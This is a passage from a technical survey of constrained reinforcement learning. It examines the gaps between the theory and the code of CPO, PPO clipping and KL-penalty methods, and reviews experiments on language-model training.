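The cost test in the code can also differ from the one the theory requires. OmniSafe compares the average change in cost per step with the slack for a whole episode, omitting the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts between them. At γ = 0.99, if a policy has a cost of 10 and the limit is 25, an update passes the test when the average change is at most 15 per step, which corresponds to 1,500 in cost return. If costs are at most 1 per step, the cost return can't exceed 100, so the test will hardly ever reject an update. The solver makes the same comparison, so the constraint has no effect there until the policy is very close to the limit. FSRL has a similar mismatch, because by default it rescales the cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1.

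Zhao and colleagues also depart from their theorem by replacing some worst-case terms in their cost bound with tuned constants or averages over states, because the exact terms are hard to estimate. Their practical test therefore no longer checks the quantity in their high-probability theorem. They report near-zero costs in their experiments, but this is evidence about the tuned algorithm rather than the version the theorem covers.

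### When the policy is already over the limit

Sampling error, or the excess that Proposition 2 permits, can leave CPO with a policy over the limit. The largest cut in linearised cost that the trust region allows is √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). If the violation is smaller than this, the solver can still find a step that should bring the cost back within the limit. If it is larger, CPO ignores reward and takes the recovery step

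x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b,

which gives the full cut. A line search follows, as usual.

The acceptance test is weaker in both cases. OmniSafe and FSRL drop the reward test whenever the policy is over the limit, while Zhao and colleagues drop it only if no feasible step exists. All three require only that the cost surrogate does not rise, even if the solver was aiming for the limit. With accurate estimates, the cost bound becomes

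J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ J_C(π_k) + √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

This bound starts from the old policy's cost rather than from the limit d, so the permitted excess could build up for as long as the policy stays over the limit.

| Situation | Reward test | Cost test | What holds, apart from estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy within the limit | Surrogate must not fall | Rise no larger than the slack | Both propositions |
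| Over the limit, feasible step exists | Dropped by OmniSafe and FSRL, kept by Zhao and colleagues | Surrogate must not rise | Cost bound relative to the old policy; reward bound only if tested |
| Over the limit, no feasible step | Dropped | Surrogate must not rise | Cost bound relative to the old policy |
| No candidate passes | Failed or not reached | Failed or not reached | OmniSafe keeps the old policy; FSRL keeps the last rejected candidate, with no bound |

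The difference in the last row arises because FSRL's code writes each candidate into the network before testing it and doesn't restore the old parameters if all ten fail. The version of ACPO in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) makes no update in that case, as the argument from the acceptance test requires.

Later methods have more elaborate recovery steps, but these don't restore the proposition. Tangri and Calliess use different recovery steps for the mean cost and their probability constraint, and their worst-case bound applies only to the normal update. *LOCU* (2026) handles several constraints at once. It combines the gradients of the violated constraints into one direction that reduces all the violations, and it stops the satisfied constraints from getting worse, but only in the linearised model.

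*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which applies CPO to financial markets, proves that a sufficiently small recovery step reduces a measure of total violation. It concludes that the policy approaches the feasible set in the long run, but this doesn't follow. The proof allows recovery to stall at a local optimum outside the feasible set, and the measure can fall at every update without reaching zero.

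### Cost shaping as a safety margin

Because of these errors, Achiam and colleagues recommend constraining a larger cost than the real one, which they call cost shaping. They add Δ to the real cost of each step, where Δ is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A state with an estimated 30% chance of leading to an unsafe one would cost an extra 0.3. The agent therefore incurs some cost before it does anything unsafe, which helps if real costs are rare.

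The safety margin is the expected discounted sum of these additions. If the shaped cost return is within the limit, the real cost return is below the limit by at least that margin. But the margin need not cover the excess in Proposition 2, so cost shaping doesn't guarantee feasibility. If the margin is too large, the trust region may contain no feasible step, and the algorithm then has to go into recovery.

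### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five simulated tasks, with 5 random seeds for the two point-mass tasks and 10 for the others. In Circle, a point mass, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid earned reward for moving around a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrow strip. For the point mass, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the point mass or the ant earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it picked up.

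The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which keeps one cost multiplier throughout training and raises it gradually while the cost is over the limit. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update. On every task, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there, with an almost exact match for the point mass. PDO usually met the limit in the end but often overshot or overcorrected first. On Ant-Circle, its cost rose sharply at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting PDO with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

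Except on Point-Gather, these curves show the shaped cost, because that is what the algorithm constrained. In a separate comparison of the real cost, CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining violation.

These results are good evidence for recalculating the multiplier at every update. They show little about the value of second-order steps, because Achiam and colleagues gave PDO the same kind of trust-region update and backtracking search as CPO and did not include a first-order method in the comparison.

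## Does clipping keep the new policy close enough for the bound to apply?

Methods based on PPO have no trust region and no acceptance test like CPO's. They try to limit the size of an update by clipping in the loss function, and the constrained versions clip the cost term as well as the reward term. The clipped losses help with the reward and cost conditions but don't enforce the divergence condition.

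### What the clipped losses measure

Let r be the likelihood ratio of a sampled action and w the clipping width, usually 0.2. The function clip(r) leaves r unchanged between 1 − w and 1 + w, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. PPO, as Schulman and colleagues defined it, maximises

R_clip = E[ min( r·A, clip(r)·A ) ],

with states and actions from the old policy. For P3O, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost term with a maximum in place of the minimum:

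C_clip = E[ max( r·A_C, clip(r)·A_C ) ].

*CSPO* (2026), a newer constrained method, uses the same pair. The table shows what each loss does with one sample.

| Sample | Its term in the loss | Where its gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reward advantage | A · min(r, 1 + w) | r above 1 + w |
| Negative reward advantage | A · max(r, 1 − w) | r below 1 − w |
| Positive cost advantage | A_C · max(r, 1 − w) | r below 1 − w |
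| Negative cost advantage | A_C · min(r, 1 + w) | r above 1 + w |

A minimum is never larger than its first argument, so R_clip never exceeds E[r·A], the unclipped surrogate gain. Likewise, C_clip is never below E[r·A_C]. At the old policy, every ratio is 1 and both losses are zero, because a policy's own advantages average to zero. So if R_clip is at least zero at the new policy, the reward surrogate has not fallen, which is condition 1. If J_C(π_k) + C_clip/(1 − γ) is at most d, the cost surrogate is within the limit, which is condition 2.

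Suppose the warehouse robot halves its probability of entering the zone, from 0.2 to 0.1. The unclipped cost surrogate falls from 10 to 5, which is also the true cost. The clipped surrogate falls only to 7.4, because lowering the ratio of a costly action below 0.8 doesn't reduce the loss any further. For the earlier proposal, which doubled both risky probabilities, both surrogates are 25, while the true cost is 30. They match because the cost loss doesn't clip the ratio of a costly action that becomes more likely. Clipping makes the surrogate pessimistic, but it doesn't correct for the states the new policy will visit.

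These statements also concern the final policy, where PPO never evaluates its losses. PPO makes several passes over the batch, called epochs, takes a gradient step on each small subset of the data, and adopts the resulting policy. Noise or a step that is too large can leave R_clip below zero. In a constrained version that minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, a large reward gain can also outweigh a cost term that is over the limit. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, because every ratio is still 1.

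An implementation could easily recompute both losses on the whole batch and reject the update if either fails. This check would enforce the reward and cost conditions up to estimation error.

### Why ratios leave the range

Once a sample's ratio has left the range in the favoured direction, it contributes no gradient, but its ratio can still move. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive in the surrogate, not the ratio or the KL itself. Suppose the warehouse has two gates that look alike to the robot, and the ratio for entering the first has already reached 1.2. If samples from the second gate still favour entering, the next gradient step will raise the probability of entering at both, because the network uses the same parameters for both.

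*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a sample's ratio can keep moving outward after it leaves the clipping range. Let g be the gradient of the whole clipped objective and ∇r the gradient of one clipped sample's ratio. If the inner product of g and ∇r has the same sign as the sample's advantage, every sufficiently small step along g pushes that ratio further out. Optimisers with momentum can add to the effect, since they carry over gradients from before the ratio left the range. In statistics over a million samples, the theorem's condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

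Some of the resulting ratios are far outside the clipping range. With an upper limit of 1.2, Wang and colleagues measured maximum ratios above 4 on all six of their simulated robot tasks. On three of them, more than 30% of the sampled ratios were out of range at the end of an update. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero and a clipping width of 0.1, the setting that earned the most reward. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48. With more epochs per batch, the ratios grew without bound.

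According to Wang and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that PPO's ratios leave the clipping range. They also tested PPO without its usual implementation tricks, such as reward scaling, and concluded that its performance depends more on these tricks than on clipping. Sun and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Engstrom and colleagues for similar findings.

Wang and colleagues only partly agree. Their experiments show that clipping restrains the update, even though it doesn't bound it. When they widened the clipping range to 0.6 or removed clipping altogether, ratios and KL divergences became much larger and learning failed on every task. Learning also failed on every task when they removed the minimum from the loss. Without the minimum, a sample whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction also loses its gradient, so nothing brings the ratio back.

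In a constrained method, the cost loss can sometimes pull the ratio back. If entering the zone has a positive cost advantage, its cost term has a gradient that lowers the ratio whenever the ratio is above 0.8. But in P3O this gradient acts only once the clipped cost surrogate exceeds the limit, because the penalty is zero until then.

### One sampled action says little about a distribution

The policies can be far apart even when every sampled ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose the old policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the new policy gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If the batch contains only the first action, its ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The KL from the old policy to the new one is infinite, because the new policy never takes the third action and the old one sometimes does. The KL from new to old is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.24, and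 the TV is 0.2.

Wang and colleagues prove that the KL from old to new can be infinite in this way for any policy with three or more actions, and for Gaussian policies over continuous actions. TRPO's trust region uses the KL in this direction. Achiam and colleagues' bound for CPO uses either TV or the KL from new to old. Both are finite in the example, so the infinite value doesn't make the bound useless here.

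Even the finite KL of 0.24 is 24 times CPO's usual radius, and the sampled ratio doesn't stop the other actions from changing more. The first action could keep its probability of 0.4 while all of the remaining 0.6 goes to the third action, which would raise the TV to 0.4. With continuous actions, a Gaussian policy can become arbitrarily narrow without changing its density at the sampled action, as long as its centre moves towards that action. As it narrows, the KL goes to infinity in both directions and the TV approaches 1.

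Qi and colleagues describe this as an estimation problem. The TV in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy. In the example, |r − 1| is 0 for the first action, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. The average is 0.4, so the TV is 0.2. Clipping compares w with |r − 1| for a single sampled action, which can be 0 or 1 for the same pair of policies. More samples per state would help, but in a continuous environment a batch rarely contains the same state twice.

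### What perfect clipping would guarantee

Suppose that every ratio, for every action in every state, did stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The TV in each state could then be at most half of 0.2. Two equally likely actions whose probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 reach this maximum of 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the error term in CPO's cost bound is

2 × 0.99 / 0.01² × 0.1 × ε_C = 1,980 · ε_C.

A trust region of radius 0.02 would give this value, which is larger than the 1,400 · ε_C that was already too loose to explain CPO's results.

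Perfect clipping would have one advantage over an average KL limit, because it would hold in rare states as well. The new policy's mean cost advantage in any state could then be at most w · max|A_C|, which makes the permitted excess

γ · w² · max|A_C| / (1 − γ)².

With w = 0.2 and cost advantages of at most 1, this is 396. Bringing it down to 1 would require a clipping width of about 0.01. So even if PPO kept every ratio within its usual range, the cost bound would be too loose to be of much use at this discount factor.

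### Improvement without closeness

There is a serious argument that PPO doesn't need to keep the policies close. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove that an idealised PPO never lowers the return and converges to the best possible one. They write R_clip as the unclipped surrogate minus a penalty that they call a drift:

drift = E[ max( 0, (r − clip(r))·A ) ].

The drift is never negative, and its value and gradient are zero at the old policy. The theorem covers any penalty with these properties.

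For PPO, the improvement part is essentially the same argument that shows TRPO's update is safe for tabular policies. Maximising R_clip splits into one problem per state, and keeping the old probabilities in a state scores zero there. The best choice therefore scores at least zero, and the new policy's mean advantage in that state is at least as large as that score. Since the mean advantage isn't negative in any state, the return can't fall, however far the policy has moved.

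The proof assumes true advantages, a positive chance of sampling every state, and exact maximisation, whereas PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on estimates. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) tries to account for these steps in the theory. N steps with learning rate α and gradients clipped to length c move the parameters a distance of at most Nαc, so one can treat the ball of that radius around the starting parameters as the set of allowed policies.

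However, the argument still fails for networks with shared parameters, as it did for TRPO, and the gradient steps may not find the maximum within the ball. Kuba and colleagues ran experiments on three small games with one random seed each, and none of the drifts they tested was PPO's clipping, so their results don't settle the matter.

The theorem does not limit a separate cost, even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose all the parcels are inside the zone and the long aisle has more of them, so that entering and taking the long aisle both have positive reward advantages. R_clip is then at its maximum whenever the entry probability is at least 0.36 and the long-aisle probability is at least 0.4. The robot's cost return is 23.4 when both probabilities are at these minimums and 125 when both are 1. An exact PPO update could pick either policy, and the theorem would correctly guarantee that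 the reward had not fallen.

Kuba and colleagues suggest that designers choose the drift to represent a risk or an expense, because their theorem bounds the total drift over a training run. That bound isn't a cost constraint, because a drift can only measure the cost of changing the policy. It must be zero when the policy stays the same, even if the robot keeps taking unsafe steps.

A version of the argument also holds for cost, under the strict condition that the new policy's mean cost advantage is zero or negative in every state. The cost return then cannot rise, however far the new policy is from the old one. Keeping C_clip at or below zero in each state would be enough to meet this condition. P3O and CPO don't meet it, because they average over states and let an update use up the available slack.

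Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, state both that PPO's clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that it benefits from the mirror-learning guarantee. Both statements can hold for the exact maximiser, which doesn't have to be close to the old policy. PPO as people run it still has no trust region, and the proof of the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In their experiments, multiplying PPO's whole update by a tuned factor other than 1 raised performance by 5–10% on two of three groups of tasks, which suggests that there is nothing special about the point where PPO stops.

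Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) prove a theorem that requires less, but in a simpler setting. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* studies a controller that plans by sampling sequences of control actions, simulating each one from the robot's current state, and shifting its sampling distribution towards the better sequences. Their method, PPO-MPPI, uses a clipped loss for this shift so that it can reuse the same simulations several times.

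If J(u) is the simulated cost of a sequence u and τ is a temperature, the controller minimises the free energy

V = −τ · ln E[ exp(−J(u)/τ) ],

which gives extra weight to low-cost sequences. The advantage of a sequence is exp(−J(u)/τ) divided by its average under the old distribution, minus 1. With this definition the change in V is exactly −τ · ln(1 + E[r·A]), where the expectation is over sequences from the old distribution. Since R_clip is at most E[r·A], any new distribution with R_clip ≥ 0 has a free energy no higher than before. The clipped loss only has to avoid falling below zero, so neither exact maximisation nor a limit on distance is necessary.

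In this setting the proof needs only the reward condition, because each sequence counts as one decision from a fixed start, so a new sampling distribution can't change the states in which decisions take place. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs the divergence condition because the visited states do change.

Their J is the quantity the controller minimises. They have no second cost with a limit, but their reasoning would extend to one. With a single decision, the cost surrogate is the exact expected cost, so a clipped cost surrogate within the limit would guarantee that the new distribution's expected cost is also within it. Like their theorem, this guarantee would hold for exact expectations and not for a finite set of simulations.

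One could treat a language model's whole response as a single action in the same way. The ratio would then be the product of all its tokens' ratios, which varies too much for reliable estimates (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*). Training therefore usually relies on token-by-token surrogates, but the problem of changing states then returns because each token changes the context for every later one.

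### Pulling the policy back

Wang and colleagues' simplest repair is rollback. Beyond the clipping range, rollback reverses the slope of the sample's term in the loss, with strength α, instead of only flattening it as plain clipping does, so the gradient pushes the ratio back. In their experiments, rollback greatly reduced the share of ratios outside the range.

They also state a theorem that an exact maximiser keeps every ratio in the range as α goes to infinity, but it is false as stated. Suppose three actions have old probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and advantages +2, +1 and −7. The best policy under an infinitely strong rollback has probabilities 0.72, 0.12 and 0.16, so the second action's ratio is 0.6, which is below the range. Rollback acts only in the direction the advantage favours, so it doesn't stop the second action, whose advantage is positive, from losing probability to the first.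 In this limit, the TV in each state still can't exceed w if no advantage is exactly zero, but the experiments used an α of 0.3 or less.

Truly PPO, the full method, checks the KL divergence between the old and new policies at the sample's state instead of the probability ratio. If the KL exceeds a threshold δ and the sample's term in the objective has improved, the loss gains a penalty of α times the KL. A theorem guarantees that the return never falls under this method, but only under conditions that the experiments don't meet.

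- It uses the largest KL over all states, while the algorithm uses the KL in sampled states.
- It sets α to TRPO's theoretical coefficient, which is 39,600 · max|A| at γ = 0.99. In the experiments on simulated robots, α was 5.
- It requires δ to be no larger than the KL of TRPO's theoretical update, so at most about 1.3 · 10⁻⁵ at the same discount factor. The experiments used 0.03 or 0.05.

The proof in effect shows that the ideal Truly PPO update has the same solution as TRPO's penalised update, which takes tiny steps. The practical version works well for reinforcement learning, reaching the target reward on one walking task in 244,000 timesteps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. The theorem doesn't explain this result and covers only reward.

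### Stopping early

A more direct fix is to measure the divergence during the update and stop when it gets too large. Sun and colleagues do this in ESPO, which drops clipping and monitors the average of |r − 1| over the batch. This average is twice the average TV, so it estimates the quantity in CPO's bound. Their reward theorem has the same form as CPO's, with the largest single advantage in place of ε. An average over thousands of samples is also much more reliable than clipping's separate single-sample tests. ESPO outperformed PPO on many simulated control tasks.

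P3O also has such a check. Zhang, Shen and colleagues say that the clipped terms keep the policy inside the trust region, but their pseudocode also stops the update when the average KL divergence from the new policy to the old one leaves a set range. CPO's bound uses the KL divergence in the same direction, so this check does more than the clipping to satisfy the bound's divergence condition.

Both methods run the check after the gradient steps, so by the time it triggers, the policy has already exceeded the threshold. P3O's pseudocode then returns that policy. A stricter version would save the parameters before each epoch and restore them if the check fails. Adding a final test of the two clipped losses would enforce all three conditions, up to estimation error, without second-order computation. The result would amount to CPO's acceptance test with a PPO update as the proposal. The permitted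 excess would still be large, because stopping at an average |r − 1| of 0.2 again gives 1,980 · ε_C.

### Masks and penalties for language models

Ratios are a particularly poor measure of policy change for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is about 0.81, so PPO with a clipping width of 0.2 doesn't clip it, although its probability has fallen by 0.19. A rare token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although its probability has risen by less than 0.01.

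Their method, DPPO, drops a token's gradient when an estimate of the divergence is above a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A more detailed one also tracks the K most likely tokens. Both are lower bounds on the true divergence, so a small estimate doesn't guarantee that the divergence is small. In the three-action example, the simple estimate is zero when the first action is sampled, although the TV is 0.2.

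*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* has the same weakness. Its theorem limits the largest divergence over all states, but the algorithm clips according to one of three estimates based on the sampled token. All three estimates are zero when that token's ratio is 1.

The experiments by Qi and colleagues do show that large changes are dangerous. They trained a small language model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100%. Methods with no trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. To prevent the collapse, it was enough to block updates that had cut the probability of a sampled token by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent it. So few updates may hardly change an average, which supports the earlier worry about average divergences.

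They also found that the choice of old policy matters. Language-model systems often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give different probabilities for the same parameters. Training collapsed when DPPO measured divergence from the probabilities that the training program recomputed, but stayed stable when it used the probabilities from the program that generated the responses. This fits the theory, because the surrogate's old policy is the one that generated the data.

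DPPO's mask shares a fault with PPO's clipping: it drops a gradient but doesn't pull the policy back, so updates from other tokens can still push the probability further out. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a quadratic penalty in a method called DRPO. The penalty multiplies each token's gradient by

1 − |change in the token's probability| / δ

when the update moves away from the old policy. The factor reaches zero at the threshold δ and is negative beyond it, which reverses the gradient. (When the update moves back towards the old policy, the minus sign becomes a plus.) This makes the update smoother, but the threshold is the optimum for one token considered alone. Other tokens' gradients can still carry the probability past it, so DRPO doesn't enforce the divergence condition either.

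DRPO also scales its penalty by the size of the token's reward advantage, so a token with zero reward advantage gets no penalty. That could be a problem in a constrained version, because a token may have no effect on reward but a large effect on cost. The penalty would then have to depend on the cost advantage as well.

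## What does a sampled KL penalty guarantee?

Another way to keep the new policy near the old one is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward surrogate. With one version of this penalty, the return provably never falls. The penalties in common use differ from that version in four ways, and one popular form doesn't restrain the policy at all.

### The coefficient in the proof

At γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient that guarantees improvement in the TRPO paper is 39,600 · max|A|. Part of the gap between this and practical coefficients is a matter of units. The theoretical surrogate is a return, which adds up advantages over about 100 steps, while PPO's loss is an average per step. In PPO's units the coefficient is 396 · max|A|. (Pinsker's inequality would allow half of that, because the TRPO proof uses a weaker inequality between TV and KL.)

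In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tried fixed coefficients β of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and 3 scored best. Many implementations rescale advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which makes max|A| at least 1. The TRPO proof then requires a β of at least 396, which is about 40 times the largest value they tried and 130 times the best-scoring one.

Even the full coefficient protects only the reward. It keeps the KL in every state below about 1.3 · 10⁻⁵, so a single update can raise the cost return by at most about 0.5 · max|A_C|. But the next update can raise it again, and the objective does not include the cost limit d. The cost-constrained version from Achiam and colleagues satisfies the limit.

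### A target is not a limit

A single β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one training run, so PPO has a version that adapts β. After each update, it measures the average KL between the old and new policies. If this is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, β doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. The new β takes effect at the next update, so PPO keeps a policy that has overshot the target. Schulman and colleagues report that in rare cases an update misses the target by a wide margin, and that β soon adjusts.

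A run can meet its KL target on average and still contain an update far above it. Suppose the target is 0.01, nine updates have a KL of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.09. The mean is about 0.01, but CPO's bound permits an excess cost of about 4,200 · ε_C at the tenth update, three times the 1,400 · ε_C it permits at the target. The rule makes such a jump more likely, because nine small updates in a row cut β by a factor of 512. An implementation could turn the target into a limit by discarding any policy that exceeds it and repeating the update with a larger β.

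The penalty does restrain learning in practice. PPO was tested on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, using a score that measures only reward and sets a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. Without clipping or a penalty, PPO scored −0.39, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed penalty, 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty and 0.82 for clipping.

### What each shortcut removes

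The practical method uses a tuned penalty coefficient instead of the theoretical one, penalizes the average KL instead of the largest, estimates the KL from samples instead of computing it exactly, and takes a few gradient steps instead of solving for the optimum.

The first two shortcuts do less damage than they might seem to. Suppose an update exactly maximises E[r·A] − β · KL, where KL is the average over states. The old policy scores zero, so the new policy's surrogate gain must be at least β · KL. It can't be negative, which is the reward condition. The gain is also at most 2 · max|A| times the average TV, and by Pinsker's inequality the average TV is at most √(KL/2). Together these give

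KL ≤ 2 · (max|A| / β)².

So every fixed β implies a trust region. If max|A| is 1, a β of 10 gives a radius of 0.02 and a β of 3 gives 0.22. CPO's usual radius of 0.01 requires a β of about 14. But the radius grows with the square of max|A|, and real batches often contain advantages several times the standard deviation. If max|A| is 5 and β is 10, the radius is 0.5.

This argument works for any new policy that scores at least zero, even if it isn't the best one. An implementation that stops after a few gradient steps could therefore recover both conditions, up to estimation error, by checking the final score. The table covers each shortcut separately.

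| Shortcut | Reward condition | Divergence condition | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned β | Holds | Holds, with the radius above | Lost |
| Average KL | Holds | Holds, since the trust-region proofs use the average | Lost, because of rare states |
| Sampled KL | Uncertain, because a low estimate can hide a worse surrogate | Uncertain | Lost |
| A few gradient steps | Lost unless the score is checked | Lost unless the score is checked | Lost |

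The cost condition is missing throughout, because the penalised objective contains no cost.

### Three estimators

For a simple policy, a program can calculate the KL in each state exactly. But a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more at every step, and storing all their probabilities takes a lot of memory, so most systems estimate the KL from the sampled token alone. They usually measure it from the policy in training, π, to a fixed reference model, π_ref, typically the model before reinforcement learning.

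Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators. Let u be π_ref(a)/π(a) for an action a sampled from π. Then

k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

Suppose that at the warehouse gate the reference policy enters with probability 0.2 and the trained policy with probability 0.4. The true KL is 0.105. If the robot enters, u is 0.5, so k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. If it goes round, u is 1.33, so k1 is −0.29 and k3 is 0.05. Weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, k1 and k3 both average to the true KL. k2 averages 0.121, so it is biased.

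The estimators also differ in how noisy they are. For two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, Schulman found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. An average over 10,000 samples would have a typical error of 20% with k1 and 1.4% with k3.

But k3 is not always the safer choice. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that k3's variance can be unbounded. Suppose the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the trained policy takes the first with a probability of one in a million. The true KL is 0.69. A batch of 10,000 samples will almost certainly not contain the first action, in which case k3 gives 0.19 and k1 gives 0.69. A monitor based on k3 would miss most of the change. The paper's estimator instead calculates the exact KL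 over all possible next tokens at each sampled position, and its variance is never higher than k1's.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that a change in the policy affects the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each action and how often each action occurs. Putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward, treated as a constant, captures only the second.

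At the gate, the true derivative of the KL with respect to the entry probability is ln(0.4/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.98. With k1 in the loss, the derivative for a single sample is 1/0.4 = 2.5 if the robot enters and −1/0.6 = −1.67 if it goes round. The average is 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 1.67 = 0. The reference policy doesn't appear in this sum, so the average is zero however far the policy has drifted from the reference.

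| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.105) | Average gradient in the loss (true gradient 0.98) | Average gradient in the reward (true gradient 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.98 |
| k2 | 0.121 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.105 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of the reversed KL, from the reference to the trained policy. Both divergences are zero when the policies match, but they lead to different policies when there is a reward to optimise. Suppose that the reference drives the robot forward at the top of the staircase one time in a thousand, that driving forward earns one extra unit of reward, and that β is 0.2. The best policy then drives forward 13% of the time under the intended penalty and 80% of the time under the reversed one. The reversed KL mainly penalises a policy for abandoning what the reference did, and only weakly for doing something the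 reference almost never did, which is often the more dangerous change.

Putting k3 in the reward can give the gradient the wrong sign. If the trained policy enters the zone with probability 0.1, a correct penalty would raise that probability towards the reference's 0.2. But k3 is 0.31 for entering and 0.01 for going round, so subtracting it from the reward makes the policy enter even less often.

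These errors arise when the samples come from the policy being trained. PPO's own penalty measures the KL from the old policy to the new one on the old policy's samples. The old policy's action frequencies stay fixed during the update, so k1 and k3 both give the correct gradient on average when used in the loss.

A reference penalty behaves worse when several gradient steps reuse the same batch. With k1 in the loss, the optimiser minimises the average of ln π over actions that the old policy chose. This makes those actions less likely, so from the second step onwards the penalty pushes the new policy away from the old one. For k3, the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens were not sampled from the current policy, the estimate is still non-negative but no longer measures the KL in either direction.

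### Experiments on language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) confirm in *A Comedy of Estimators* that k1 in the loss has zero expected gradient on fresh samples, so it does not regularise the policy, and that k3 has a biased gradient whether it is in the reward or the loss. They trained two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 maths problems, with fresh samples for each update and β between 0.05 and 1.

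With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values. Where Qwen stayed stable, it scored about the same as without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to the gradient. They also report worse instability when updates reused a batch, which fits the argument about old samples. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure in diffusion language models. The KL estimate fell below zero, which is impossible for a true KL, and the gradients kept growing.

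Training collapsed partly or completely at every β with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss, but the only unbiased choice of the four, k1 in the reward, gave better models. In relative terms, Qwen's scores at β = 0.05 were 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on science questions, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher.

These results favour a correct gradient over a biased one, but they don't show that the penalty itself helps. Scores fell as β rose, and in a separate experiment on code reasoning, a smaller Qwen model did best with no penalty. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from policies several updates old. A β of only 0.005, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, then stabilized training that otherwise broke down. None of the experiments measured a safety cost.

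### Corrections from 2026

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, fix the estimators by multiplying them by π(a) divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient restores the missing second effect. For k3 at the gate, the corrected gradient is 0.83 + 0.15 = 0.98, the correct value. If the samples come from an older policy, a further weight corrects for the difference. To reduce noise, they also propose calculating the KL exactly for the few most likely tokens and sampling only the rest.

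These repairs treat each token separately, but an early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by modifying GRPO, a common relative of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. The modified version subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of k1 from that token to the end of the response.

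This amounts to putting k1 in the reward, except that they apply it after GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. When they applied it before standardisation, it changed the group's mean and spread, and training collapsed on all three models they tried. Shah and colleagues' success with k1 in the reward is consistent with this, because their main experiments used a method that doesn't divide by the group's spread.

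The correction had mixed results. On problems from a 2024 maths competition, the largest model solved 64% within 16 attempts with the correction and 51% with the usual penalty in the loss. A smaller model solved 41% with the correction and 47% with the usual penalty.

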